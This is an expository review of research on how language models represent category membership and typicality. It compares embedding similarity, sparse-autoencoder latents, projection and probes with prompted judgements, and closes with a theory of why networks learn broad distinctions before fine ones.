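The typicality column ranks the birds sensibly, but cosine similarity puts robin last. In the dot product of "penguin" and "bird", frequency contributes 6 × 9 = 54 and typicality only 1 × 3 = 3. The typicality ranking can still be recovered from the vectors if you know which direction encodes it.

Vectors in real models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but a few dimensions can dominate the cosine similarity between them. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) calculated how much each dimension contributed to the cosine similarity of random pairs of tokens in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In two of XLNet's late layers, one dimension out of 768 contributed over 99% of the average similarity. When they removed the largest contributor from BERT's 11th layer, the new similarities explained only about 5% of the variance in the original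 ones, so the pairs of words that looked most similar were often different from before.

These "rogue dimensions" had little to do with meaning. Their values depended heavily on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text, and setting them to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. A simple correction is to standardise the vectors by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every dimension varies by the same amount. This brought cosine similarity closer to human similarity judgements in almost every layer. The final layers then matched those judgements about as well as the middle ones did, although earlier researchers had concluded that information about word meaning deteriorates in the final layers.

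Newer models also have extreme dimensions. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, found between 4 and 38 of them, out of several thousand dimensions, in the last layers of eight decoders. In five of the models, these dimensions mostly made the model more likely to predict common tokens next. When the researchers set all the other dimensions in the last layer of OLMo 2 13B to zero, the model predicted "the" for 21,532 of 50,000 passages. They didn't test how the extreme dimensions affect cosine similarity, but comparing words in such a layer could partly reflect which common words are likely to come next.

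Shani and colleagues don't describe standardising their vectors, so rogue dimensions may have lowered some of their contextual scores, such as BERT-large's score at its best clustering layer. Rogue dimensions are less likely to explain the low static scores, because removing the largest dimension from the input embeddings of BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet hardly affected the similarities. Word frequency could still affect the static scores, since it can influence many dimensions at once. A 2015 study by Schnabel and colleagues, cited by Timkey and van Schijndel, found that static embeddings contain a lot of information about frequency and that this biases cosine similarity.

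### The geometry of broad and narrow concepts

The category name may also be a poor reference point because of how models represent hierarchies. Kiho Park and colleagues argued in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025) that the vector for a narrower concept, such as "bird", equals the vector for the broader concept, such as "animal", plus a component at a right angle to it. They supported this with evidence from Gemma and Llama 3 models, using hundreds of concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

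Suppose the same were true of the items and category names in a typicality test. The vector for robin would be the vector for bird plus a component r at a right angle to it, and their cosine similarity would be

cosine(bird, robin) = |bird| / √(|bird|² + |r|²)

This depends on the length of r but not on its direction. If "bird" has length 3 and robin and penguin each add a component of length 1, both have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with "bird", even if robin's component represents singing in gardens and penguin's represents swimming in cold seas.

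The calculation only illustrates what could happen. Park and colleagues first adjusted the space so that the directions with the most variance no longer dominated, then estimated each concept's vector from many words instead of using the embedding of the category name. They studied how categories nest inside one another, so their work doesn't establish that models represent typicality.

### Comparing words by their active features

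In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, published in August 2026, Nikolai Bolik, Lennart Stöpler and Artur Andrzejak repeated the tests of category boundaries and typicality using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a learned direction, or latent, each f is how strongly that latent is active, and b is a constant. For any one input, nearly all the f values are zero. In the study's main example, the vectors have 640 dimensions and the dictionary has about 16,000 latents, but the autoencoder typically uses only 60 to 150 at a time. Researchers use these networks because many latents respond to something people can name, such as a topic or a type of object.

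Bolik and colleagues listed the latents active for each word and compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of latents active for both words divided by the number active for at least one. Suppose "bird" activates latents for animals, feathers, flight and eggs, "robin" activates animals, feathers, flight and gardens, and "penguin" activates animals, feathers, swimming and ice. "Robin" shares three of five latents with "bird", a similarity of 0.6, while "penguin" shares two of six, or 0.33. If latents worked like this, their overlap would be a good measure of typicality.

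They first tested category boundaries, using k-medoids, a relative of k-means that can work with any measure of distance between pairs of items. Here are the AMI scores from each model's best layer:

| Model | Cosine similarity | Latent overlap (best autoencoder) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
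| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Overlap did slightly better than cosine similarity for the three largest Gemma models and worse for the rest. The comparison favours overlap for the Gemma models because the table shows the best of six autoencoders for each.

The study also helps resolve the conflict between the AMI scores in Shani and colleagues' main text and those in their appendix. With static embeddings and cosine similarity, Bolik and colleagues got scores between 0.06 and 0.12, much closer to the appendix than to the 0.45 in the main text. Their best-layer scores are much nearer to the 0.55 that Shani and colleagues reported for contextual embeddings. The two studies used different clustering methods, slightly different versions of AMI and mostly different models, so the scores needn't match exactly. But it now seems likely that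 clustering can recover little of the human grouping from most decoders' input embeddings, and much more from their later layers.

Bolik and colleagues scored typicality separately for each category, which avoids the problem of pooling categories. For most categories, both latent overlap and ordinary cosine similarity had correlations near zero with human ratings. The main exception was crime, for which static cosine similarity had a strong negative correlation in many models and a strong positive one in Llama 3.1 8B. Pooling therefore probably doesn't explain why decoders scored so poorly in the original study.

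Bolik and colleagues don't describe checking that the rating scales ran in the same direction, which may complicate their results. If Rosch's 1975 scale still ran the opposite way to McCloskey and Glucksberg's, real agreement with people would appear as positive correlations in some categories and negative ones in others.

Latent overlap also discards information that could matter for typicality. It counts a latent as active or inactive, so a flight latent that is very active for robin and barely active for penguin counts equally for both. Latents for grammar or sentence position count as much as those for feathers. The number of tokens also affects the similarity score, because the researchers combined the latents from all of a word's tokens. If "bird" has 100 active latents and a three-token bird name has 250, their similarity can't be higher than 0.4, even if the longer list includes every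 latent on the shorter one.

The main results come from Gemma 3 270M, which has only 270 million parameters. The appendix reports the same weak typicality correlations in models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the main model's small size is not enough to explain them.

### What happens when a shovel is yellow

Bolik and colleagues also tested whether a word's latents behave like a list of its features. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "yellow" should add latents without removing any that represent the shovel. Autoencoders with enough latents mostly passed this test on artificial vectors made by adding known features together.

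The researchers then built 200 sequences of phrases from real nouns, adding up to five adjectives to each, and compared the latents active at the noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel." and "This is a yellow shovel." Adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents, with a higher share in deeper layers. The first adjective usually had the largest effect.

Some of those latents may have had nothing to do with shovels. Adding "yellow" also moves "shovel" one place to the right and separates it from "a", so latents for position or grammar could switch off even if the model's representation of the shovel stayed the same. That would also help explain why the first adjective mattered most. A useful control would be to lengthen the sentence without describing the shovel, as in "This here is a shovel."

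A latent can also switch off in one layer without the model losing the information. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the latents that switched off had been active in an earlier layer, mostly at the noun itself. Whatever the cause, this is a reason not to treat a word's active latents as a list of the features the model represents for that thing, and it makes the near-zero typicality scores weaker evidence about what the model represents.

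### Projecting words onto a single feature

Another approach is to measure one feature at a time. For example, subtracting the vector for "small" from the vector for "large" gives a direction that should represent size. A researcher can then rank animals by how far their vectors extend in that direction:

size score = animal · (large − small)

Semantic projection ranks words by their position along a direction in the embedding space, such as the one from "small" to "large". Grand and colleagues applied it to static word embeddings in 2022 and compared the rankings with human ratings for 52 combinations of category and feature, such as animals by size. The method can rank the same animals differently by size and by danger, whereas cosine similarity gives each pair of words a single score regardless of the feature.

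Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, projected the input embeddings of Gemma 3 models onto 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. They defined each scale by taking the difference between the two opposites in each of ten pairs and averaging the results. The positions of 301 words on these scales correlated with ratings from a survey of people in the United States at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale. Results for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 were similar but somewhat weaker.

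Decoders' input embeddings therefore contain graded human judgements, even though Shani and colleagues found very little typicality in embeddings of the same kind. Both studies used cosine similarity, but Kozlowski and colleagues compared each word with a feature direction instead of a category name. This choice may matter more than the formula. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because distinguishing kind things from cruel ones across the whole vocabulary may be easier than ranking 50 birds by typicality.

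Kozlowski and colleagues also found that whitening the vectors, which gives all directions equal variance and removes correlations between them, lowered the average match with human ratings by about 20%. People's ratings on different scales are related (things they call soft also tend to be kind), and whitening removes some of that shared structure. Standardising helped Timkey and van Schijndel because the dominant dimensions in their models' later layers reflected punctuation and position, but in input embeddings a direction with high variance may be meaningful.

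### Projection in a larger model

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, reported much higher correlations when they compared Grand and colleagues' ratings with the internal states of Llama 3 70B. For each combination of category and feature, they gave the model the two extremes, such as an ant and a whale for the size of animals, and asked it to rate the other items. They took a vector for each item from inside the model and projected it onto the line between the extremes. The median correlation with human ratings was 0.82, and 48 of the 52 combinations had correlations above 0.5. The correlation was weakest for clothing rated by age.

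Those vectors come from a model that is about to give a rating, so they partly reflect its answer. A vector for "robin" in "This is a robin." comes from a sentence with no instruction to rate anything. The results show that Llama 3 70B can work out fine distinctions when asked, but not that its vector for the word always contains them. Xu and colleagues also found that Llama did better than GloVe on most combinations, but for GloVe they had to use pairs of opposites, such as big and small, instead of the two extreme items.

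In another test, the model read a definition and had to supply the word. Xu and colleagues represented each concept with a vector, the model's internal state just before it answered. They averaged the vectors in each of 23 categories and assigned each concept to the category with the nearest average, leaving that concept out of its own category's average. This put 90.6% of concepts in the right category, compared with 77.9% for FastText, a set of static word embeddings.

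That result is far more impressive than an AMI of about 0.5, but the task was easier. K-means has to find the groups without labels, whereas this method starts with labelled examples of each one. The researchers also left out concepts that belonged to more than one category. And definitions often name the category, as in "a small songbird with a red breast", so the model may only have had to retain that information from its input.

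The same kind of vectors did less well at predicting which of three things people would pick as the odd one out. They were right 52.4% of the time, compared with 43.5% for FastText and 33% by chance. Because people disagree with each other, the highest achievable accuracy was an estimated 67.7%. The model had most trouble when people's choices depended on colour or texture. This may matter for typicality if people consider robins typical birds partly because of how they look.

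### How a probe can learn the answer itself

Projection requires a researcher to choose the direction. A probe learns it from examples. In its simplest form, a linear probe, it multiplies the model's vector h by a table of learned weights W and adds a constant:

prediction = Wh + b

Probes read information from a model's internal vectors without changing the model. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), probes accurately identified the subject, verb and object of a sentence from a single vector. A probe for typicality would take the vector for "robin" and predict how typical people rated it.

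A related method keeps the comparison between two words but learns how much each dimension should count:

similarity(u, v) = Σ wᵢuᵢvᵢ

In the two-dimensional example, if frequency has a weight of 0 and typicality a weight of 1, the scores with "bird" are 9 for robin, 6 for eagle and 3 for penguin, which is the right order.

A probe can learn the ratings itself instead of finding them in the model's vectors. The vectors in Llama 3 70B have 8,192 dimensions, while Rosch's 1975 data has only 552 items. With so many more weights than items, a linear probe can usually reproduce any set of ratings exactly, including random ones. Its fit to its training items is therefore almost worthless as evidence, and researchers have to test it on new items. The three classic lists also share some words, so a careless split could put "robin" in both the training data and the test.

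Even a probe's success on new items can be misleading. Pooling categories can inflate its score, so researchers should test each category separately. A probe might also rely on how familiar a word is, so it should beat a prediction based on word frequency alone. Researchers can also shuffle the ratings within each category and retrain the probe. Hewitt and Liang proposed a similar "control task" in 2019, in which a probe has to learn random labels. If the probe does nearly as well on these as on the real labels, its success reflects its own capacity to learn.

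Researchers can train the same probe on static embeddings to find out whether a language model adds anything to simple word associations. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) provides code for running this baseline on any labelled set of words. Xu and colleagues applied several of these controls when they used Llama's vectors to predict brain activity in people looking at pictures. They tested the predictions on concepts left out of the training data, compared them with results from shuffled data, and checked how much Llama's vectors added to FastText's.

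A probe that passes all these tests shows that information is available, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers can change the vector and see whether the model behaves differently. Kozlowski and colleagues moved words along one of their 28 directions and asked the model about the others. Moving "winter" toward "beautiful", for example, could also make the model more likely to call it kind. These side effects were larger between scales whose directions were more closely aligned, so the model's answers depend on how the directions are aligned.

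*Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) compared two ways of predicting how people classify events, for instance as possible or not. Projections of a language model's internal states matched people's classifications better than the probabilities the model gave to sentences about the events did.

### Whether fine distinctions are lost

The evidence doesn't show that models lose fine distinctions within categories. Llama 3 70B's typicality correlations were close to zero on the two larger datasets at its best clustering layer, yet Xu and colleagues could predict people's ratings of many individual features from its internal states. The information needed for those ratings must have been in the model, even though comparing each item's vector with that of its category name didn't reveal it.

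A low typicality score also doesn't limit how later layers can use a vector, because their learned weights can pick out a direction that barely affects the cosine between two words.

The low scores still reflect a difference between models, because Word2Vec did much better than the decoders on the same measure. Cosine similarity can therefore show typicality when typicality makes up a large enough part of the vectors, which it doesn't in most decoders. These decoders may still represent the attributes that make a robin typical without giving them the same importance that people do, and high scores for size or danger don't rule that out.

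A stronger case that the model loses typicality information would require probes trained on typicality ratings to fail at every layer, predicting the ratings of new items no better than word frequency or probes trained on shuffled ratings do. Even then, a different kind of probe might succeed.

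## Asking models for typicality, similarity and feature judgements

Researchers can also ask a model directly how typical a robin is of birds, instead of comparing its vectors. The question specifies the judgement to make, and the answer can draw on every layer. Even a small commercial model, prompted in English, gave typicality ratings that correlated with people's at 0.69, far above the correlations from embeddings. However, psychologists had published the human data before OpenAI released the model, so it may have memorized some of the answers.

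### Earlier typicality scores

The first attempts used word vectors and had little success. According to Gupta and colleagues, Heyman and Heyman (2019) found that word2vec's typicality rankings had an average correlation of only 0.29 with people's across 16 categories. Misra and colleagues (2021) instead used the probabilities that language models give to sentences, and large versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2 reached correlations of up to 0.40 on Rosch's ten categories. Shani and colleagues found almost no typicality in the embeddings of these two model families, so the sentence probabilities may have reflected information that cosine similarity missed.

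By 2023, GPT-4 could rate how typical whole texts were of a category. It rated how typical book descriptions were of a literary genre, and how typical tweets by members of the US Congress were of a political party. Its ratings matched people's at least as well as those of the best earlier method, which had needed extra training on hundreds of thousands of documents.

### Typicality in five languages

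Gupta and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for typicality ratings in five languages. They told the model to answer as an adult from the relevant country and explained typicality using a robin and a penguin as examples. The model then rated each item from 1 to 10, decimals included, in eight categories: animals, clothes, fruits, musical instruments, professions, sports, vegetables and vehicles. The researchers averaged ten answers per item and compared the ranking with how many people had named each item when listing members of the category.

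| Language | People who listed items | Estimated share of training text | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 200 | 2.9% | 0.74 |
| English | 246 | 28% | 0.69 |
| German | 20 | 1.8% | 0.46 |
| Spanish | 284 | 2.8% | 0.44 |
| Portuguese | over 300 children | 2.3% | 0.17 |

The amount of training text doesn't explain these differences, since French did best with about a tenth as much text as English. The human data may matter more. The German lists came from only 20 people, so their measure of typicality is too noisy for even a perfect model to match closely. The Portuguese lists came from children.

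People's typicality ratings also varied by language, with correlations between pairs of languages ranging from 0.25 to 0.71. English and French were the most similar. The model's ratings in different languages had correlations of 0.33 to 0.78, and languages in which people gave similar ratings tended to be ones in which the model did too.

The human figures aren't a ceiling for the model's scores, because people who share a language should agree more than people who don't. The researchers could compare languages only on the items in all five lists, which left six for clothes and six for vehicles. With six items, even a correlation of 0.8 isn't statistically significant.

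GPT-4o-mini may have partly applied English speakers' typicality judgements to other languages. When it was prompted in German, its ratings correlated with English speakers' data at over 0.58 and with German speakers' data at 0.46. But the first correlation covers only the shared items, and the small German sample would lower the second.

The averages also hide large differences between categories. Agreement was high for animals but generally low, and sometimes negative, for professions, vegetables and vehicles.

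### Naming one member of a category

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested much newer models, up to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but asked them to name a category member instead of rating one. The 105 models received 96 short prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", usually eight times each. For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the answers with the first items that American students listed in a study from around 2004.

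On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers but only 36% of the students'. Oak, for example, made up 95% of the models' answers for trees and 31% of the students'. The models almost never gave some answers that were common among the students. When asked for a fruit, 14% of the students named orange first, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were orange.

When Parikh counted only each model's most frequent answer, models and people had the same top answer in just 5 of the 14 categories that could be compared this way. Their typicality rankings could still correlate well, because swapping the top two fruits in a list of 50 barely changes the overall ranking.

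The models' favourite answer was also the most common one in general text for only 14 of the 96 categories. Potato is a more common word than carrot, yet carrot made up 92% of the models' answers for vegetables and potato less than 1%.

The usual pattern was reversed for countries. Two-thirds of the students named the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers and spread the rest across Japan, France, Canada and others. People's answers depend on where they live, and a model has no home country unless the prompt gives it one.

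### Less variety than people

Models also give less varied answers than people in free association, where people say the first word that a cue brings to mind. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, gave three models 490 cues, 100 times each, and compared their answers with those of 100 people per cue. People gave an average of 38.4 different first answers per cue, compared with 14.5 for Mistral 7B, 6.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.4 for Qwen 2.5 32B. For "beach", Qwen answered "sand" every time, while 47% of people gave that answer.

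The answers became more varied but less typical of people's when the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among likely tokens. Qwen hardly changed and still averaged only 2.6 different answers at the highest temperature tested.

Longer answers show a similar narrowing. Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández (2026), in *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared lists of animals from 82 people with lists from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked the models to answer as people with 30 different occupations, which should have encouraged variety. The human lists still covered a wider range of animals, as measured by embeddings, and consecutive animals were further apart. No temperature setting reproduced the human pattern on all the measures.

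Averaging ten answers from one model helps less than averaging answers from ten people, because people's individual differences largely cancel out, while many of a model's quirks recur in each answer. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) found that averaging five randomly sampled ratings, instead of using a single rating made without randomness, raised the correlation with human ratings by only 0.032.

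### Choosing the odd one out

Hebart and colleagues collected 4.7 million choices in which people had picked the odd one out of three objects, and derived 66 dimensions from them, including how metallic or valuable an object is. Each object has a score on every dimension, and the probability that people will pair objects i and j is

p(i, j) = exp(wᵢ · wⱼ) / (the sum of the same term over all three pairs)

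where w is an object's list of scores. Suppose there are only two dimensions, being an animal and flying, and the scores are (1.5, 1) for a robin, (1.5, 0) for a penguin and (0, 1.5) for an aeroplane. People would pair the robin with the penguin 63% of the time, the robin with the aeroplane 30% and the penguin with the aeroplane 7%. Removing the animal dimension reduces the first figure to 15%, while removing flight raises it to 83%. Being an animal makes the larger difference, so it is the main reason for leaving out the aeroplane.

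E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, used this method to identify the main dimension behind people's choices. They then gave the same task to Qwen3-VL models, which accept pictures as well as text. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched people's.

| Model size | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step | After training on human choices |
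|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8 billion | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| 30 billion | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

Guessing would score 33.3%, and disagreement between people limits the score to about 68.7%. When the models answered directly, they covered 11% to 23% of the distance from guessing to that limit. When they reasoned first, they covered 54% to 62%. The largest model did worst without reasoning and best with it, so a model's immediate answer can greatly understate what it can work out.

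The training included written explanations based on the main dimension behind each choice. Without the training, telling the smallest model which dimension to use reduced its score from 53.4% to 49.0%, possibly because people's choices often depend on several dimensions, while the prompt restricted the model to one.

Models match people better on the overall pattern of similarities than on single choices. Before the training, similarities among 48 objects based on the choices of an older model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, had a correlation of 0.73 with those based on people's choices. After the training, the correlation was 0.81. Du and colleagues reported in 2025 that human-like object concepts emerge in such models without special training. The 0.73 correlation supports that view more than the scores for single choices do.

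### Sensory, social and emotional features

Models trained mainly on text seem likely to do worst on what people learn through their senses. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) cites evidence of such a weakness, published by Qihui Xu and colleagues in 2025. Training on images can reduce this weakness.

Hong and colleagues' own results suggest that emotion and animacy may be more persistent problems. They asked 20 Mandarin speakers and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, to rate 766 verbs and nouns on ten scales: perception, motor, space, time, socialness, animacy, emotion, attention, causality and drive. All but one of the 50 correlations between model and human ratings were statistically significant. Agreement with people increased with the estimated size of the model on eight scales, including perception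 and motor, but not on emotion or animacy.

The researchers then used the ratings to predict brain activity. They recorded one person's brain activity while that person told eight stories, and that of 22 people who later heard the recording. They then measured how well the word ratings explained the match between the speaker's and listeners' brain activity. Overall, the models' ratings did about as well as the human ones. The patterns differed on individual scales, especially animacy, emotion and socialness. The researchers attribute this to people's bodily and social experience, but all the brain results depend on a single speaker.

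Kriegmair and Wulff collected ratings of over 100,000 words from ten open models, using 14 published scales, five of them about the senses. The models' average correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.48 to 0.67. On average, 17% of the variation in ratings came from consistent differences in how particular models rated particular words. This share was 5% for how pleasant a word is, 14% for the sensory scales and 34% for how strongly a word suggests one gender. Because of such differences, GPT-4o-mini's typicality ratings can't represent those of language models in general.

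Prompting cannot elicit some judgements from a model. *To Words and Beyond* (2026) found that, without examples, models' predictions of how memorable words and sentences are did not correlate with human data. Training on a few hundred human judgements generally aligned the predictions with human judgements. As with a probe, though, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from information the model already had and how much came from the examples.

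### Associations and category relations

In *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026) examined whether models distinguish category relations, such as doctor and physician, from associations, such as doctor and hospital. Starting from about 12,000 words, they built three networks each for people, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The first linked each word to its free associations, the second to the words in its definition, and the third to its synonyms, opposites, and broader and narrower terms.

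They then tested whether merging any of the networks would lose information about how the words are connected. For people, every merger lost information. For both models, the association and category networks could be merged with little loss, while the definition network remained distinct. The researchers concluded that the models lack some human-like knowledge of categories. If so, the models' answers share a weakness with some word vectors, which also mix association with similarity.

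But only the associations in the "human" networks came from ordinary people. The definitions and category relations came from WordNet, whose compilers worked systematically. Mistral's network of category relations had about 237,000 links, compared with 95,000 for WordNet, so Mistral may have included many loosely related words. People might also include such words if asked to list synonyms and broader terms from memory. A fairer comparison would give people and models the same instructions for all three networks and include larger models.

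### Category boundaries in insurance disputes

Whether a contract covers a loss can depend on the boundary of an everyday category. In one US case, a judge asked language models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" while considering whether it included installing a trampoline. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested how well models can answer such questions, using 138 invented disputes, each already judged by about 30 people. In one dispute, a driver claims for a damaged GPS unit under a policy that covers car "accessories".

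GPT-4 matched people best of the 15 models. Its probabilities explained 60% of the variation in how many people thought the policy applied (a correlation of about 0.77). With a cut-off chosen using the human answers, it predicted the majority view in 83% of the disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

Some of GPT-4's errors were large. In one dispute, an artist fills a bath with paint, the bath cracks and the paint damages the house. The policy covers "escape of water", which it defines as a sudden flow of water. GPT-4 strongly favoured paying the claim, but only 17% of people thought the policy covered it.

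The models' answers also depended heavily on wording. The researchers asked each question in nine ways, for instance by reversing "yes or no" or by asking whether the model disagreed that the person was covered. Models gave the same judgement for every wording in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. GPT-4 was among the more consistent models, giving the same judgement for at least eight of the nine wordings in about half the disputes.

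People would probably be inconsistent too, especially with double negatives, but the human participants answered only one version of the question. The researchers deliberately chose models that, except for GPT-4, had little training beyond text prediction and following instructions, and they took each model's first token as its answer. Step-by-step reasoning helped a lot in the odd-one-out task, so these results are weak evidence about newer models that reason before answering.

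### Why answers and embeddings can disagree

The question "How typical is a robin of birds?" makes some information more relevant, such as size, flight and how often people mention robins as birds. A model's later layers can use that information even where cosine similarity doesn't capture it. A model that reasons before answering can also write down the relevant features and then compare them.

Another explanation is that text contains direct statements about typicality. A model may have read that robins are typical birds without organising its own category of birds around robin-like members. It could then give human-like ratings when asked but show little sign of typicality in other tasks. Typicality also affects how quickly people recognise a robin as a bird, even when nobody has asked them about it.

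Differences other than prompting partly explain the gap between Gupta and colleagues' correlations and the embedding scores. Gupta and colleagues tested a different model on different words, scored each category separately, and used how often people named an item instead of how typical they rated it. Researchers could measure the effect of prompting by comparing cosine similarity, a probe and direct questions on the same items, with one open model and one set of typicality ratings. Prompting wouldn't necessarily match the ratings best, since *Is This Just Fantasy?* found that internal states matched people's judgements about events better than sentence probabilities did.

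### Working out an answer or recalling it

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini's training data may have included published typicality data. If so, the model could score well by reproducing human ratings instead of using information about robins to judge how typical they are of birds.

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found signs that models had memorised published psychological questionnaires, especially widely used ones such as a 44-item personality test. Larger models in the same family generally showed stronger signs. Psychologists have used Rosch's lists for decades, so models could have memorised those too, though a questionnaire is easier to memorise than the average ratings of 552 words.

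Two results suggest that models don't simply reproduce human data. The scales that Kriegmair and Wulff used were all public, yet the models' average correlations with the published ratings were no higher than 0.67. Hong and colleagues collected their human ratings for their own research, so those ratings are unlikely to be in the models' training data, and the models' ratings still agreed with them. Neither study tested typicality, so recall could still explain models' typicality judgements.

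A model that merely recalls a statement may also fail to adjust its answer correctly when the statement is qualified. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) measured, for example, the probability that a model gives to "fast" after "Airplanes are", and how it changes when the sentence begins "Red airplanes", "Airplanes with strong engines" or "Airplanes with broken engines". It tested 199 pairs of categories and features on Pythia and OLMo 3, open models that had not been instruction-tuned.

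For the smallest Pythia model, adding a supporting detail (such as an aeroplane's strong engines) raised the probability of the related feature (that it is fast) in 82% of cases. For the largest models this happened only about half the time, which is about what chance would give. The researchers suspect that larger models memorise plain statements such as "aeroplanes are fast" more strongly. But larger models are also better at predicting what people write, and people who mention an aeroplane's strong engines may go on to say something less obvious than that it is fast.

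The following controls would help separate recall from computation in typicality ratings:

| Control | Expected result if the model recalls published ratings | Expected result if it works out typicality |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with new ratings from similar people, unpublished when the model was trained | Closer match to the old ratings than to the new | Similar match to both |
| Ask for the published average rating of particular items | Accurate figures | Rough guesses |
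| Describe invented birds and ask how typical they are | Poor match with people | Good match with people |
| Ask about a specific setting, such as birds seen from a ship | Little change in the ratings | Changes similar to people's |

The comparison with new ratings works because every sample has chance peculiarities. If Rosch's students happened to rate one bird unusually low, a model could not infer that from facts about the bird. A model that reproduces such peculiarities has probably seen the data. The two groups need to be similar in size and background, since a real change in opinions since the 1970s could also make one set of ratings easier to match.

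For models with public training data, such as OLMo, researchers can search that data for the published lists. They could also train two copies of a small model, one with the lists and one without, and compare their ratings.

Access to a model's internal states allows a more direct test. If a model works out typicality from features, changing its representation of whether a bird flies should change its typicality rating for that bird, and a similar change should affect ratings of furniture less. If the model instead stores a rating for each word, these changes should have little effect.

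## How broad and fine distinctions are learned during training

Theory gives good reasons to expect language models to learn broad distinctions before fine ones. A model might learn early in training that robins and penguins are birds, but only much later how they differ. This order could leave it with good categories but a poor grasp of how typical each member is, though it need not, because a network can learn something late and still learn it fully. In the best-known theory, typicality isn't learned late.

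### Why a network learns broad distinctions first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out exactly how a very simple network learns the features of things. The network receives the name of an item, such as canary, and predicts the item's features. In between is a hidden layer, whose values are the network's internal vector for the item. Each of the two steps only multiplies by a table of weights:

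prediction = W₂W₁x

where x identifies the item. Training starts from tiny random weights and gradually adjusts them to reduce the squared error of the predictions.

Suppose there are four items in two pairs. All four share one feature, the two items in each pair share another, and each item has one of its own.

| Feature | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
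| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition splits a table like this into separate patterns and gives each a singular value, which measures its strength. Here we can find the values by counting the features that items share. Canary has three features, and it shares two of them with salmon and one each with oak and rose.

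| Pattern | Calculation | Singular value |
|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 | √7 ≈ 2.65 |
| Animals against plants | 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| Canary against salmon | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| Oak against rose | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |

The numbers 7, 3, 1 and 1 also measure how much variation each pattern accounts for, so the finest distinctions account for the least. The four numbers add up to 12, the number of ones in the feature table.

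Saxe and colleagues showed that the network learns each pattern in a time of

t = (τ / s) ln(s / ε)

where s is the singular value, ε is the pattern's tiny strength at the start, and τ depends on the learning rate. The logarithm changes slowly, so the time is roughly proportional to 1/s. If ε is 0.001, the network needs 3.0τ to learn what all four items share, 4.3τ for the split between animals and plants, and 6.9τ for the differences within each pair. The patterns reach these percentages of their full strength along the way:

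| Time | Shared by all | Animals against plants | Within each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5τ | 51% | 9% | 2% |
| 2.5τ | 99% | 77% | 13% |
| 3.5τ | 100% | 99% | 52% |
| 5τ | 100% | 100% | 96% |

The network learns the patterns in order because it has two layers. Each layer's weights change in proportion to the other's, so a pattern grows faster as it gets stronger, and a larger singular value speeds this growth. A network with a single layer of weights lacks this feedback and learns all the patterns at about the same time.

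At 2.5τ, partway through training, a two-layer network has mostly learned what animals share but has barely begun to separate canary from salmon. It therefore predicts "flies" for salmon with a strength of 0.38, compared with 0.06 for oak. The correct value for both is zero, which the network later reaches. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to young children's belief that worms have bones, a belief they are unlikely to have learned from experience.

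### Extending the theory to text

In text, counts of which words occur together can play a role similar to that of a table of features. Karkada and colleagues showed in 2025 that the vectors learned by models like word2vec can be expressed through the strongest patterns in a table of these counts, adjusted for how common each word is.

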